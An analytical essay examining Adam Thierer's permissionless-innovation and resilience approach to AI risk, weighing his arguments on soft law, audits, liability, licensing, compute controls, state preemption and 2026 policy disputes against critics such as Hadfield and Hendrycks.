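# Adam Thierer's resilience and adaptation approach to AI risk

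## Where the argument comes from: four ways to respond to a risky technology

Adam Thierer is an American policy analyst who has written about digital technology and its regulation since 1991. He is a resident senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, D.C., which he joined in 2022 after twelve years at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. His earlier employers include the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation, according to R Street's staff profile, *Adam Thierer*.

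Thierer holds that people should be free to build and release AI systems without asking permission, and that society should handle the risks mainly by adapting to them, building defences and correcting harms once they occur. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* he called AI "the most important general-purpose technology of modern times" and described the push to regulate it early as "bottling up intelligence and knowledge". His position had not softened by September 2026, when he and his R Street colleague Nicholas Thielman responded to a congressional bill to ban superintelligent AI in *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism*.

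Thierer developed nearly all of this reasoning while writing about webmail, social networks and smartphones. He later extended it to AI, notably in policy studies he published in 2023.

### Two defaults

Thierer calls the central dispute in technology policy the "permission question," which is whether people must get officials' approval before releasing something new. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014, revised 2016), he describes two answers. The precautionary principle holds a technology back until its developer or a regulator has shown that it is acceptably safe. Permissionless innovation lets people develop and release a technology without prior approval and deals with problems as they appear.

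Each response is a default rule for what happens before anyone has proved a technology safe or harmful. Someone who favours permissionless innovation can still accept a ban, and someone who favours precaution can still approve most new products eventually. Thierer, who favours permissionless innovation, writes that it is "not an absolutist position that denies any role for government". He would also leave ordinary law in place, so the operator of a private drone that causes damage could be held liable in court, as a driver can. The approaches differ on who has to make the case and what innovators may do in the meantime.

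Drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Thierer puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. An innovator cannot prove that a product will never hurt anyone, and a critic can always describe some way it might, so a rule that requires such proof can never be satisfied.

This argument works well against the principle as Thierer words it, which requires developers to prove that their inventions won't cause any harm. It works less well against milder versions. *Risk and Safety*, an article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky, reproduces one that San Francisco enacted in 2003. Under that version, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a sufficient reason for the city to postpone protective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Neither that rule nor a licence that depends on passing a named set of tests requires anyone to prove a negative. Thierer needs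 his other arguments, about cost and learning, against rules of this kind.

### The four responses

Before he had reduced the matter to two defaults, Thierer drew a finer scale. It comes from a law review article about the internet, *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), and runs from the most restrictive response to the least:

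1. Prohibition tries to eliminate a potential risk by suppressing the technology, through product bans, information controls or outright censorship. Thierer identifies this response with the precautionary principle.
2. Anticipatory regulation covers any policy short of prohibition that controls or curbs how people use the technology. His examples include licences, administrative rules with sanctions, and restrictive default settings.
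3. Resiliency (most writers say "resilience") means preparing people for the risk through education, transparency, labelling and tools with which they can protect themselves. Government may help, but Thierer thinks it cannot impose resiliency from above.
4. Adaptation means learning to live with the risk through trial and error, experience, coping mechanisms and social norms.

Hammers are at the bottom of the scale. They smash fingers and occasionally kill, but nobody needs a licence to own one, and people learn from their injuries. Uranium is at the top, because its potential for catastrophe leads most governments to forbid private ownership. Thierer calls both cases extreme and says most real disputes are between anticipatory regulation and resiliency.

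The alarm over sexual predators on MySpace and Facebook in the mid-2000s illustrates all four responses. The Deleting Online Predators Act of 2006, an attempt at prohibition, would have blocked social networking sites in publicly funded schools and libraries. It won 410 votes in the House of Representatives but did not pass the Senate. Some state attorneys general proposed that sites verify their users' ages, a form of anticipatory regulation. Thierer wanted resiliency: lessons in "digital citizenship", parental controls, privacy settings, and public campaigns such as OnGuard Online, which the Federal Trade Commission hosts. Adaptation happens anyway, as families gradually introduce children to the internet and children learn whom to ignore and when to get an adult.

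The border between resiliency and adaptation is blurry. The economist Lynne Kiesling, who admired the article, gave an example in *How Fear Affects Policy*. She writes "CHECK ID" on her credit cards where the signature should go. Shop clerks and other customers see this precaution and some may copy it, so it can become a custom.

In a footnote to the 2013 article, Thierer concedes that most families leave most parental controls unused and that many households will never touch the privacy tools. He replies that this doesn't prove market failure, because what matters is that the tools exist for those who want them. That is a fair point about consumer choice, but it is an odd account of resilience, because unused tools don't protect anyone.

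### Fear and threat inflation

Thierer blames fear for legislators' continued use of bans when resiliency works well. He calls an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology, especially one that young people use, a "technopanic". These panics, he says, are driven by threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger or more urgent than a disinterested analysis would support. He borrowed the term "threat inflation" from the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, who had applied it to foreign policy. He argues that many people have reasons to inflate threats: bad news sells papers, security firms profit from worried customers, and alarming research attracts grants. Parents also forget that their own parents had similar worries about comic books.

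Showing that someone has inflated a danger requires a disinterested estimate of its size, because their motives for exaggerating don't tell you how big it is. Thierer had something like this for the internet, where he could cite falling rates of youth crime, teen births and suicide. There are no such figures for a technology without a track record.

### Trial and error: the debt to Wildavsky

Thierer took the core of his positive case from Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley who died in 1993. Just after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky defended his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All" in a letter to *American Scientist*, *Trial Without Error* (1979). He set out the full theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988).

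Wildavsky contrasts two strategies. Anticipation tries to stop harm before it happens. Resilience lets people try things, accepts that some trials will go wrong, and relies on learning from the damage and recovering. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain that anticipation requires knowing what the bad outcome will be, how probable it is, and how to prevent it without making matters worse. Resilience requires much less foresight, but it does need a stock of general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and organisational capacity, that people can use against problems they never expected.

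Wildavsky's example was AIDS. In *Aaron Wildavsky*, an interview for the programme Social Thought, he said he knew of nobody who had had the remotest idea such a disease could appear, so nobody could have prepared a remedy. It helped that a biotechnology industry already existed. He distrusted forecasting in general. He had asked around and searched the literature for predictions of important developments in his lifetime, using computers, nuclear warfare and feminism as test cases, and reported that he found none. Nuclear warfare is a poor choice, since physicists foresaw the bomb years before anyone built one. If forecasts are that bad, a policy of prevention means spending heavily on dangers that never arrive, with money that could have improved people's health. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite an estimate by Peter Huber that for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 percent rise in income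 reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

Their broader evidence is that rich, inventive societies are also the healthiest. This is real evidence, but it does not separate the effects of trial and error from those of anticipatory regulation. The article opens with the growth of the Food and Drug Administration, the Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators since the late 1950s. Americans kept getting healthier while both strategies were in use, and comparing rich countries with poor ones cannot show how much each contributed.

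In 2013 and again in 2016, Thierer quotes a passage in which Wildavsky argues that if you may do nothing until you know how it will turn out, you can do nothing at all, and meanwhile the hazards you already live with go on doing harm. Thierer's own example is the playground, where school and park administrators removed jungle gyms because they feared injuries and lawsuits. The Norwegian psychologist Ellen Sandseter objects that children master fear by climbing a little higher each time, and studies have found that children injured in a fall before the age of nine are less likely to fear heights as teenagers. Researchers who studied 34 day-care centres found that stricter licensing codes had made playgrounds duller and might be depriving some children of their only exercise. In this example, caution can do harm and children can learn from an injury, provided they recover from it.

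Wildavsky said in the Social Thought interview that we should prevent a harm when we know what will happen, how and when, and have a remedy that is no worse than the disease. In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), he and Sanford Weiner used a different test. They wrote that a society needs to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover when its surroundings are so precarious that the slightest error could spread into catastrophe. If a danger is poorly understood and society could not recover from it, someone applying the second test would not wait and learn, as the first test would allow.

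### Costs that nobody sees, and panics that pass

Thierer's second reason for preferring resiliency and adaptation is that people mostly can't see the benefits a ban prevents. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, it offered a gigabyte of storage while Yahoo gave less than ten megabytes, and paid for it by matching advertisements to words in users' messages. Privacy groups tried and failed to stop the matching, and by mid-2012 about 425 million people used the service. If they had succeeded, Thierer argues, the free service might never have reached the public. No one would have missed it, and no regulator would have had to answer for the loss. This is a sound point about political blame. It shows that counting the harms a ban avoids leaves out the benefits it prevents, but not that those benefits always outweigh the harms.

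Thierer also argues on practical grounds that attempts to restrict digital information will often do more harm than good, because it is easy to copy and travels over networks with no central point of control. Resiliency looks better where control would fail anyway. He borrows from the technology writer Kevin Kelly the idea that the proper response to a bad technology is a better one, much as the remedy for bad speech under American free-speech doctrine is more speech. This is an early form of defensive innovation, the development of new technology to counter the harms of technology, which is important in his later writing on AI.

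The book's fourth chapter added a historical argument that people first resist a new technology, then adjust to it, then absorb it into ordinary life. Thierer gives eight cases: the telegraph, the telephone, the camera, the transistor, caller ID, radio-frequency identification tags, Gmail, and phone services that use a person's location. In 1858 the *New York Times* called the telegraph "too fast for the truth". In 1966 *Life* magazine warned of cheap bugging devices, which the transistor had made possible, but the expected wave of amateur eavesdropping never came.

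The camera, one of the eight, led Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis to call for regulation in their 1890 essay "The Right to Privacy", which they wrote partly in alarm at snapshots. Thierer stresses that people adapted to the camera through etiquette. But he also calls their essay the most important ever written on privacy law, which suggests that law helped too. He acknowledges in general terms that muddling through "sometimes includes legal remedies to rectify serious harms".

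### Soft law

In *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance*, Thierer (2020) writes about innovators who work around rules they regard as outdated. He argues that law increasingly lags behind technology, and he proposes soft law as an alternative. Soft law consists of standards, codes of practice, agency guidance and negotiated agreements that guide conduct without the binding force of legislation. It operates with ordinary "hard" law in the background, and it adjusts faster but has weaker enforcement. Thierer suggests that soft law, despite its flaws, may be better than every form of technological governance tried before it.

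This was a concession to his opponents. A largely European movement for "responsible innovation" wants developers to consider safety, privacy and other values during design. Thierer did not object to this as long as it wasn't written into binding preemptive rules. He asked the movement's advocates to accept informal methods, and told his own side to stop dismissing them as Luddites. He also described halfway forms of precaution, such as American car regulation, where manufacturers sell cars that meet established safety standards and recall those that prove defective. This moved his position from the sharp choice in the earlier book toward the graded scale of 2013.

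Thierer mentions AI only briefly in that discussion. He dismisses worries about killer machines and "AI run amok" as "far-fetched fantasies", and points instead to robotic exoskeletons that help people with spinal injuries walk. The exoskeletons are a good reason to want robotics, but they aren't evidence of how likely the bad outcomes are.

The book also restates what critics must show before the state may step in, though Thierer's wording of the test is inconsistent. The book lists six marks of a serious harm, joined by "or": high probability, tangibility, immediacy, irreversibility, catastrophic scale and a direct threat to people's lives. In the R Street Institute interview, Thierer gives the first five and joins them with "and". An unlikely catastrophe might therefore justify limits in advance under the book's wording, but not under the interview's, which requires high probability.

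The main weakness of the historical argument is that the early cases give little help in choosing between them. All eight technologies in the chapter on adaptation carry or capture information. Their harms were mostly lost privacy, nuisance and embarrassment, and people could recover from them. A user who disliked Gmail, for example, could leave it. The list also includes no technology whose early critics turned out to be right, such as asbestos or leaded petrol. Thierer anticipates the objection that muddling through in the past does not guarantee doing so again, but replies only that the record deserves "serious investigation and respect". Elsewhere in the book he grants that the case for "policy prudence" is easier to make for human cloning and genetic experimentation, and says that most innovation debates raise less weighty issues.

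## How adaptation, defence and remedies after harm are meant to work for AI

Thierer set out his programme for AI in two R Street studies. In March 2023, in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023), he defended permissionless innovation as the starting point. In April, in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he described who would deal with the problems that follow. The programme relies on resilience and adaptation, the two least restrictive of the four responses to risk he set out in 2013, backed by ordinary law. He wants to reduce risk but thinks trying to eliminate it is unrealistic.

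### Freedom to develop as the default

Thierer sums up permissionless innovation for AI as "innovation allowed" and compares it to the presumption of innocence. His precedent is the Clinton administration's 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which called for the private sector to lead on the internet and for governments to avoid unnecessary new rules.

Thierer says computing was "born free". Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no licence to launch a computer or a program, whereas broadcasters did need a licence to operate. He blames the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for decades of delay in wireless services. At a hearing in 1959, people laughed at an economist who proposed that the FCC auction radio spectrum, and the FCC adopted auctions only in the 1990s. By 2021 the digital economy, which developed under lighter regulation, accounted for 10.3 percent of American output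 and 8 million jobs.

This history is better evidence against some kinds of regulation than others. The FCC's licences rationed the airwaves and shielded incumbents from competitors, but they did not test whether products were dangerous, so their failure is weak evidence of how a safety test for AI would turn out. Thierer grants that the internet brought unforeseen privacy and security problems, many of them still unsolved, but argues that nobody could have solved them all in advance without holding back the technology's development.

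### Standards and audits without a mandate

Thierer's plan relies mainly on soft law before harm occurs. Professional bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers write standards, companies apply them as they design and update their systems, and federal agencies bring the parties together. Thierer adopts two ideas from advocates of precaution: developers should build ethical values into a system from the start, and people should stay "in the loop" at critical stages. He calls these "wise principles" but says they need not always come from regulators.

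Principles for AI are already common. Researchers at Arizona State University counted 634 soft-law programmes for AI from 2016 to 2019. Governments had started more than a third of them. In a 2022 survey of 225 AI start-ups, 58 percent had a set of principles. These figures don't show that any product became safer. Thierer concedes that the first phase was "aspirational" and that success depends on turning values into development practice.

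Thierer suggests certifying chief ethical officers, using the privacy profession as his model. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, founded in 2000, trains and certifies privacy officers, and data-driven industries accept its credentials even though the United States has no general federal privacy law. Chief ethical officers would help their companies earn seals of approval, like the Kitemark that British standards officials have awarded since 1903.

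Thierer points to reputation, customers, insurers and the wish to avoid lawsuits as pressures on companies to comply. One of his own cases shows that such pressure can work but is fragile. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for drones armed with them, against the advice of its AI ethics board. Nine board members resigned in protest and Axon halted the project. The board had no power to stop the drones and succeeded through publicity, which works only if outsiders hear about a dispute and care about it.

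The threat of regulation also gives companies a reason to follow soft law. Thierer tells developers that certification would relieve some of the pressure for formal rules, so it is in their interest to make it work.

Audits are the most demanding of these tools. An auditor checks, before or after release, how well a system meets commitments on issues such as privacy, safety or bias. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked for advice on AI accountability. Thierer replied in *Comments of the R Street Institute* that government should encourage audits but not force companies to undergo them. He wanted the NTIA to build on the voluntary risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

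Thierer's main worry about mandatory AI audits is delay. Some scholars want to model the audits on the National Environmental Policy Act, under which agencies assess the environmental impact of major federal projects. Thierer notes that these assessments were sometimes shorter than ten pages at first but now average more than 600 and take four and a half years, while developers update some AI systems weekly or even daily. He also fears that whichever party held power would use audits to influence what online platforms allow people to say, as the FCC once used pointed letters to influence broadcasters.

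The environmental law is an extreme case, and a mandate with a fixed deadline and a short list of tests might work quite differently. Thierer's deeper objection is that auditing an algorithm is nothing like auditing a ledger, because there is no agreed measure of the right amount of privacy or safety. If he is right, this also counts against voluntary audits, because their seals of approval depend on the same measurements.

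He also advised the NTIA to judge AI systems by their outcomes instead of their design. This is sensible, because even the engineers who train these systems often can't explain a particular decision. But a test before release can also measure performance, so preferring outcomes does not settle whether officials should evaluate a system before or after its release.

### Powers that agencies already have

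When a product causes harm, Thierer turns first to existing agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including false claims about what an AI product does. Civil rights, housing and credit laws already forbid discrimination, and Thierer expects officials to apply them to algorithms. The three federal agencies that cover vehicles, medical products and consumer goods can take defective products off the market. The agencies can act once a violation or defect is discovered, but they have wide discretion over which cases to pursue, so the remedy depends on their willingness to act.

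Thierer's best example is Tesla's February 2023 recall of about 362,000 vehicles over its "Full Self-Driving" software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration required the company to correct the problem with an over-the-air update. A recall like this can be quick because the manufacturer can reach every copy of the software, which a developer can't do after publishing a model for anyone to download.

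In his comments to the NTIA, Thierer noted that the federal government has 2.1 million civilian employees and more than 430 departments, and he asked the agency to evaluate their existing powers before pursuing new policies. He is much less willing to let agencies stretch those powers, and warned that none could require AI audits without clear authority from Congress. Remedies for a harm that no existing law covers would therefore have to wait for Congress, and Thierer's case for soft law is partly that Congress seldom manages to legislate.

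### Courts and insurers

People who suffer harm can also sue for negligence, defective design, failure to warn or breach of contract. Thierer expects judges to extend these doctrines to AI case by case, as they did with earlier technologies. The prospect of paying damages also gives developers a reason to make their products safer before anyone is harmed. Insurers press for safety too. Thierer cites organisations that improved their cybersecurity partly because their underwriters demanded it, and he expects insurers to cover a growing range of algorithmic risks.

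Thierer relies on courts to remedy harm from AI, yet he worries that American courts will impose too much liability. His favourite precedent, Section 230, also fits poorly with that reliance. This 1996 provision shields online companies from liability for what their users post. Thierer says it has probably produced more economic growth than any other law of the past half century, by freeing those companies from the constant threat of lawsuits. The internet platforms he admires therefore developed without one of the main remedies after harm, so they are a precedent for the freedom to innovate but not for the combination of freedom and liability that he proposes for AI.

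### Education and AI literacy

Education was central to Thierer's plan for protecting children online, but for AI he gives it less space and a somewhat different purpose. He wants the NTIA, NIST and other agencies to promote digital literacy, chiefly to "lessen public fears" about algorithms and robots. Developers have a reason to help, since people don't adopt systems they distrust, but Thierer says they often fail to coordinate with others to educate the public. Government would organise the effort and keep it going as the technology spreads.

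In the April study he adds that people should learn a healthy balance of trust and scepticism. That aim can conflict with calming them down, because a user who learns that chatbots invent facts is better protected but probably more worried. Literacy also helps mainly with systems that people knowingly use, so it does little for a loan applicant who never finds out that an algorithm turned her down.

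### More technology as the remedy

Thierer writes that the most effective solution to technological problems "usually lies in more innovation, not less", though he does not use the phrase "defensive innovation" in either study. In the March study, the sentence appears in a passage about competition, so the innovators are mostly rival companies. If one firm sells an unsafe or intrusive product, another can profit by offering a better one.

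The April study gives examples closer to defence. One is red teaming, in which developers attack their own system under controlled conditions to elicit harmful outputs, then update it to prevent them. Thierer cites work by the AI company Anthropic and agrees with its researchers that the field lacked shared norms for publishing the results. He recommends collecting more and better data to counter bias, whereas many privacy advocates want companies to collect less.

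He also discusses iterative amplification, a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A person trains a weak AI and, as it improves, uses several copies of it as assistants, hoping that this team will always be smarter than the system in training. Thierer presents this as a way to keep humans in the loop, but he also quotes Christiano as saying that the human's role becomes "kind of minimal" by the end of training. Christiano was describing what he hoped would happen, and no one had shown that the method worked as a safeguard.

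Competition gives companies a reason to build the defences their customers will pay for, but less reason to protect other people. The victim of a voice-cloning scam, for example, is usually not a customer of the company that made the cloning software, and Thierer does not explain who would pay to protect her.

### Exceptions, and a harder line in 2024

Thierer would allow advance restrictions on AI uses that meet his test for probable, serious harm, and he has named some military robots and automated facial-recognition policing as candidates. In the April study, he argues that government uses of algorithms need greater oversight because governments have coercive powers that private companies lack, a reason that fits both examples. He also accepts that "some ex-ante constraints may eventually become more necessary", but he would use existing remedies first.

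Neither candidate is a general-purpose model from a private company. Thierer also doesn't say who decides whether a harm is probable enough to justify an exception, or on what evidence. Those questions may be manageable for a military robot built to kill, but most of the dispute over frontier AI is about them.

Thierer kept most of this programme when he testified before Congress's Joint Economic Committee in June 2024. *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2024) again starts from the freedom to innovate. He asked Congress to have all 439 federal departments review how their existing rules apply to AI, looking for outdated rules that burden the technology and for gaps that Congress could fill with "targeted remedies".

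He also asked for a "learning period moratorium" on new AI agencies, licensing systems and liability schemes. The moratorium would also override conflicting state rules. He had not proposed this in the 2023 studies, where he wrote only that forbearance would often be the best first option. A moratorium would turn that judgement into a commitment. It would also weaken the soft law he favours, because developers who need not fear new rules have less reason to accept audits.

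### A worked example: Waymo in November 2026

Thierer presents US policy on driverless cars as a model for other uses of AI. In 2016 NHTSA considered requiring federal approval before companies could sell highly automated vehicles, as aviation regulators do with aircraft. Aircraft certification typically takes three to five years, and for the Boeing 787 it took eight years and 200,000 hours of staff time. The Department of Transportation moved away from the idea and issued guidance on what companies "should consider". Thierer argues that long delays would have done harm because human drivers kill and injure so many people.

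Waymo's driverless taxis have since been a large test of this approach. On November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. A week later its cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (*Fortune*, November 2026). By the end of November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026).

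Much of this went as Thierer would hope. The restrictions covered the roads where the cars had failed and left the rest of the service running. Stopping the service altogether could have led to more injuries. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, in an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 that *Fortune* also reported.

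That is a large difference, though Waymo has an interest in the result and its data stop before the November incidents. The distance is also too short to conclude much about deaths. The United States has a little more than one traffic death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would average only about three over that distance.

Regulation of driverless cars combines correction after harm with restrictions imposed beforehand. Thierer's account covers federal policy, but California also has its own rules. Under section 38750 of the state's Vehicle Code, the Department of Motor Vehicles must approve a company's application before the company can put driverless cars into public service. Waymo also needed a permit from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The state barred the cars from freeways without waiting for an injury.

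California thus combines advance permission, continuing supervision and recalls. Waymo built a large service under those rules, so prior approval does not always bring the paralysis that Thierer expects. But the permits did not prevent the freeway failures, which fits his view that regulators cannot find every problem beforehand. The recall without a fix is a difficulty for both approaches, because people can know that a product is defective without knowing how to repair it.

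## His critique of AI safety regulation, and the replies

A regulator can say roughly what bad performance means for a driverless car, but this is harder for frontier AI models because they have no single job. Thierer objects most strongly to proposals that would control how companies build these models, and his case is much better against some proposals than others.

### Licensing and prior approval

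Some legal scholars want AI systems to be unlawful by default. Before releasing a system, its developer would have to show that it is not harmful, and then either certify it or get a regulator's approval. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) objects that such rules would cut short the trial and error by which people learn about risks.

He also argues that compliance costs burden small firms most. Thierer (2025) told a House Judiciary subcommittee, quoting an interview with the government reformer Jennifer Pahlka, that "paperwork favors the powerful". A related worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, often by keeping out their competitors. The broadcast licences that Thierer criticises had this effect.

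In September 2023, Thierer debated frontier AI with Gillian Hadfield, a lawyer and economist, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. He warned that AI policy could become "an all-out war on computation" (Brookings Institution transcript, *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023). Hadfield had co-written a paper that proposed licences for frontier models, but she agreed with him that nobody yet knew what standards a licence should require. She wanted to start by requiring companies to register the largest models with a national agency before selling access to them. Companies would have to disclose each model's size, training data, known capabilities and test results.

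Thierer's argument about learning supports Hadfield's proposal, because society learns little from trial and error if only the company can see the results. She pointed out that academic laboratories could not reproduce or test the largest models, and that companies no longer published the kind of detail they once gave about GPT-3. Thierer answered that no technology in history had been studied so much before it spread. That may be true of AI as a subject, but a regulator cannot learn from the general literature what one company's unreleased model can do.

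Thierer and Hadfield were closer than they sounded. Thierer said he was "all right with certain types of registration" and would not argue against transparency, though he raised trade secrets and security as complications. They still disagreed about what a registry might lead to. Hadfield called it the "seed crystal" of a new agency, which could refuse to keep a model on the register if the company served forbidden users. A registration that officials can withdraw is close to a licence, so Thierer has some reason to fear that registration would turn into licensing.

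How much this would hurt small firms depends on the threshold. Hadfield's rule covers only the largest models, which few start-ups train. Thierer complained that nobody had proposed a convincing way to draw the line, whether by parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), training data or computing speed. The complaint is fair because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation, so any fixed number will go out of date. But an agency can revise the number, which is partly why Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who spoke before the debate, preferred agencies. He had spent more than two years on a single bill about facial recognition, and fixing a mistake in a statute takes another act of Congress.

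Hendrycks had the best reply to Thierer's preference for voluntary standards. He said AI companies might all like to be more careful, but each fears that a less scrupulous rival will overtake it. Employees left OpenAI to found Anthropic with a stronger focus on safety, but in his view competition then pushed Anthropic to behave much like OpenAI. A binding rule would let them all slow down together. Thierer accepted that companies need some pressure. He said their promises at the White House were not really voluntary, because a "sword of Damocles" hung over the room, and that some of that was fine.

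Thierer would also rely on existing agencies. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) disagree in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* and want a new expert agency. They compare American technology policy to badly patched software, because the government keeps stretching laws that Congress wrote for other industries, and each new patch makes the next one harder. Thierer's approach works well for medical devices and cars, which existing agencies already know, but less well for general-purpose models, which Congress has not made any of those agencies responsible for examining.

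### Pauses, computing power and treaties

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Others proposed limiting the size of models or creating a global regulator. In his June 2023 study, Thierer asks whether such controls are practical and whether they could create a bigger danger than the one they address.

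The history of arms control makes Thierer doubt that international controls on AI are practical. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built biological weapons on a massive scale. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, refused to sign the 1997 treaty against landmines. In 2023 inspectors reported that about 2.5 tons of uranium had gone missing in Libya. Thierer argues that if governments struggle to keep track of drums of uranium, they will hardly do better with software.

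Thierer sees enforcement as the bigger danger. A worldwide limit on AI research would require governments to watch scientists and computers everywhere, which could lead to global tyranny. If diplomacy failed, countries might turn to sabotage. He cites Stuxnet, the computer virus that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, and warns that similar attacks on AI facilities could start a wider conflict.

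These are good arguments against treaties that nobody can check, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate. Thierer acknowledges that the nuclear record is better. The world had more than 63,000 nuclear weapons in the 1980s and fewer than 14,000 when he wrote. He says nobody can tell how much of the credit belongs to international agreements and how much to the high cost of making the weapons. He adds that material costs would not hold back computing in the same way.

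That last claim is much less convincing now. In their September 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, Thierer and Nicholas Thielman cite a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on building AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. Governments can count the physical equipment this requires. Lieu made a similar point at the Brookings Institution in 2023, saying that training and running ChatGPT took about 25,000 very expensive Nvidia chips, so everyone basically knew which companies were doing such work.

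Hendrycks thought chips gave the United States leverage. Thierer had told the audience that China owned 227 of the world's top 500 supercomputers and the United States 118. Hendrycks replied that those machines presumably ran on ordinary processors, whereas AI training uses graphics processors (GPUs), and American companies dominated the GPU market.

Thierer also mentioned Falcon 180B, an open model from the United Arab Emirates that he thought Western governments could not control. But its developers trained it on up to 4,096 GPUs through Amazon's cloud service, according to Hugging Face, which hosts the model, so the US government could have had a say during training. Thierer is right that there was little left to control once the developers had published the model, because anyone could then copy it.

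Limits on computing power are therefore most promising when applied to frontier AI before release. They weaken as developers learn to do more with fewer chips, and smugglers can move chips across borders. Thierer accepts narrowly targeted export controls on AI hardware and software, though he expects buyers to find other sellers unless many countries take part. His position assumes that governments can track chips at least roughly.

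Thierer recommends constant communication between governments, developers and professional bodies. He gives the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow as a model, and would consider an international body that certifies developers who follow voluntary standards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This shows that rivals will talk, as Thierer expected, but not whether they would accept limits.

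### State laws and the moratorium

Thierer objects to state regulation mainly because there is too much of it and the laws conflict. In September 2025 he told the House subcommittee that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. He calls this a "patchwork". A company that serves the whole country might face dozens of definitions of "high risk" AI, and small companies are the least able to afford the lawyers. He quoted three Democratic governors with similar worries. One was Jared Polis of Colorado, who signed his state's AI law and has called on Congress to override laws like it.

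Most bills never become law, so counting them exaggerates the problem. Two of Thierer's complaints are also in tension. He says that fifty states will produce a confusing mix of rules, but also that companies everywhere will have to follow the strictest large state. If they all follow California, they face one set of rules, and his objection is really to what those rules require.

His position is also in some tension with his faith in trial and error, since states that try different rules are running an experiment. He answers that the experiment fails if one state's rule governs everybody, because a state that wants lighter regulation never gets to try it.

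Thierer proposed a "learning period moratorium" in 2024 to stop state AI regulation while Congress decided what to do. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a version that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI rules for ten years. In the Senate, Thierer supported a late compromise between Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz, but it collapsed, and on July 1 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

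In his September testimony he said Congress could try again or could override particular kinds of state law. Under his plan, states could not regulate frontier laboratories and models or require audits for algorithmic bias. NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would oversee the safety of frontier models, and Congress could give them more money and authority. States would keep their consumer protection and civil rights laws and could decide how their own police and schools use AI. Congress might also add transparency requirements or "tailored liability rules".

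Critics of this approach say that it would remove state rules before any federal rules replace them. Thierer's own precedents support this criticism. He lists aviation, railways, and food and drug safety as fields where Congress overrode the states, but in each of these a federal agency enforces binding safety rules. The medical device clause he quotes bars states from adding to or departing from federal requirements, so it presupposes that federal requirements exist. His plan for AI leaves such requirements optional, and NIST mostly writes guidance that companies may ignore.

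The speed of AI progress makes such a gap more serious. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from a toy to something that reshapes every field of policy. In the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicts that the new Democratic Congress is unlikely to pass comprehensive AI legislation and that states will keep adding to the patchwork. He means this as a warning about the states, but it is also a reason not to block them, because if he is right, no federal law would fill the gap any time soon.

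### The disputes of 2026

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In their R Street Institute essay, Thierer and Thielman say the bill would pause AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison, measures they call authoritarian.

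They also accuse Sanders of contradicting himself. He has proposed that the government take half of the leading AI companies and spend AI profits on public programmes, yet a ban would shrink those profits. This is a weak argument against the ban, because somebody who believes that superintelligence could be catastrophic will happily give up the revenue. Thierer and Thielman make a stronger objection to the power the bill would create. A department that can enforce an open-ended pause with prison sentences would have enormous discretion over who may develop AI.

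Thierer had raised a similar objection in June, against the Trump administration. The government had used its export control powers in a dispute that ended with the takedown of an Anthropic model. Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute defended Anthropic, although they disagreed with its support for regulation. In remarks reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026), they warned that "arbitrary, unexplained" use of these powers would make companies delay new models. They wrote that the government should not keep every laboratory under threat without indicating when or why it might act.

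In 2023 Thierer had been fairly relaxed about such a threat, perhaps because companies then knew what the White House wanted from them. The complaint he and Chilson make is persuasive, but it also supports the case for legislation. A statute could specify which findings justify withdrawing a model, who decides, and how a company can appeal. Chilson and Thierer say the existing powers came with no such explanation.

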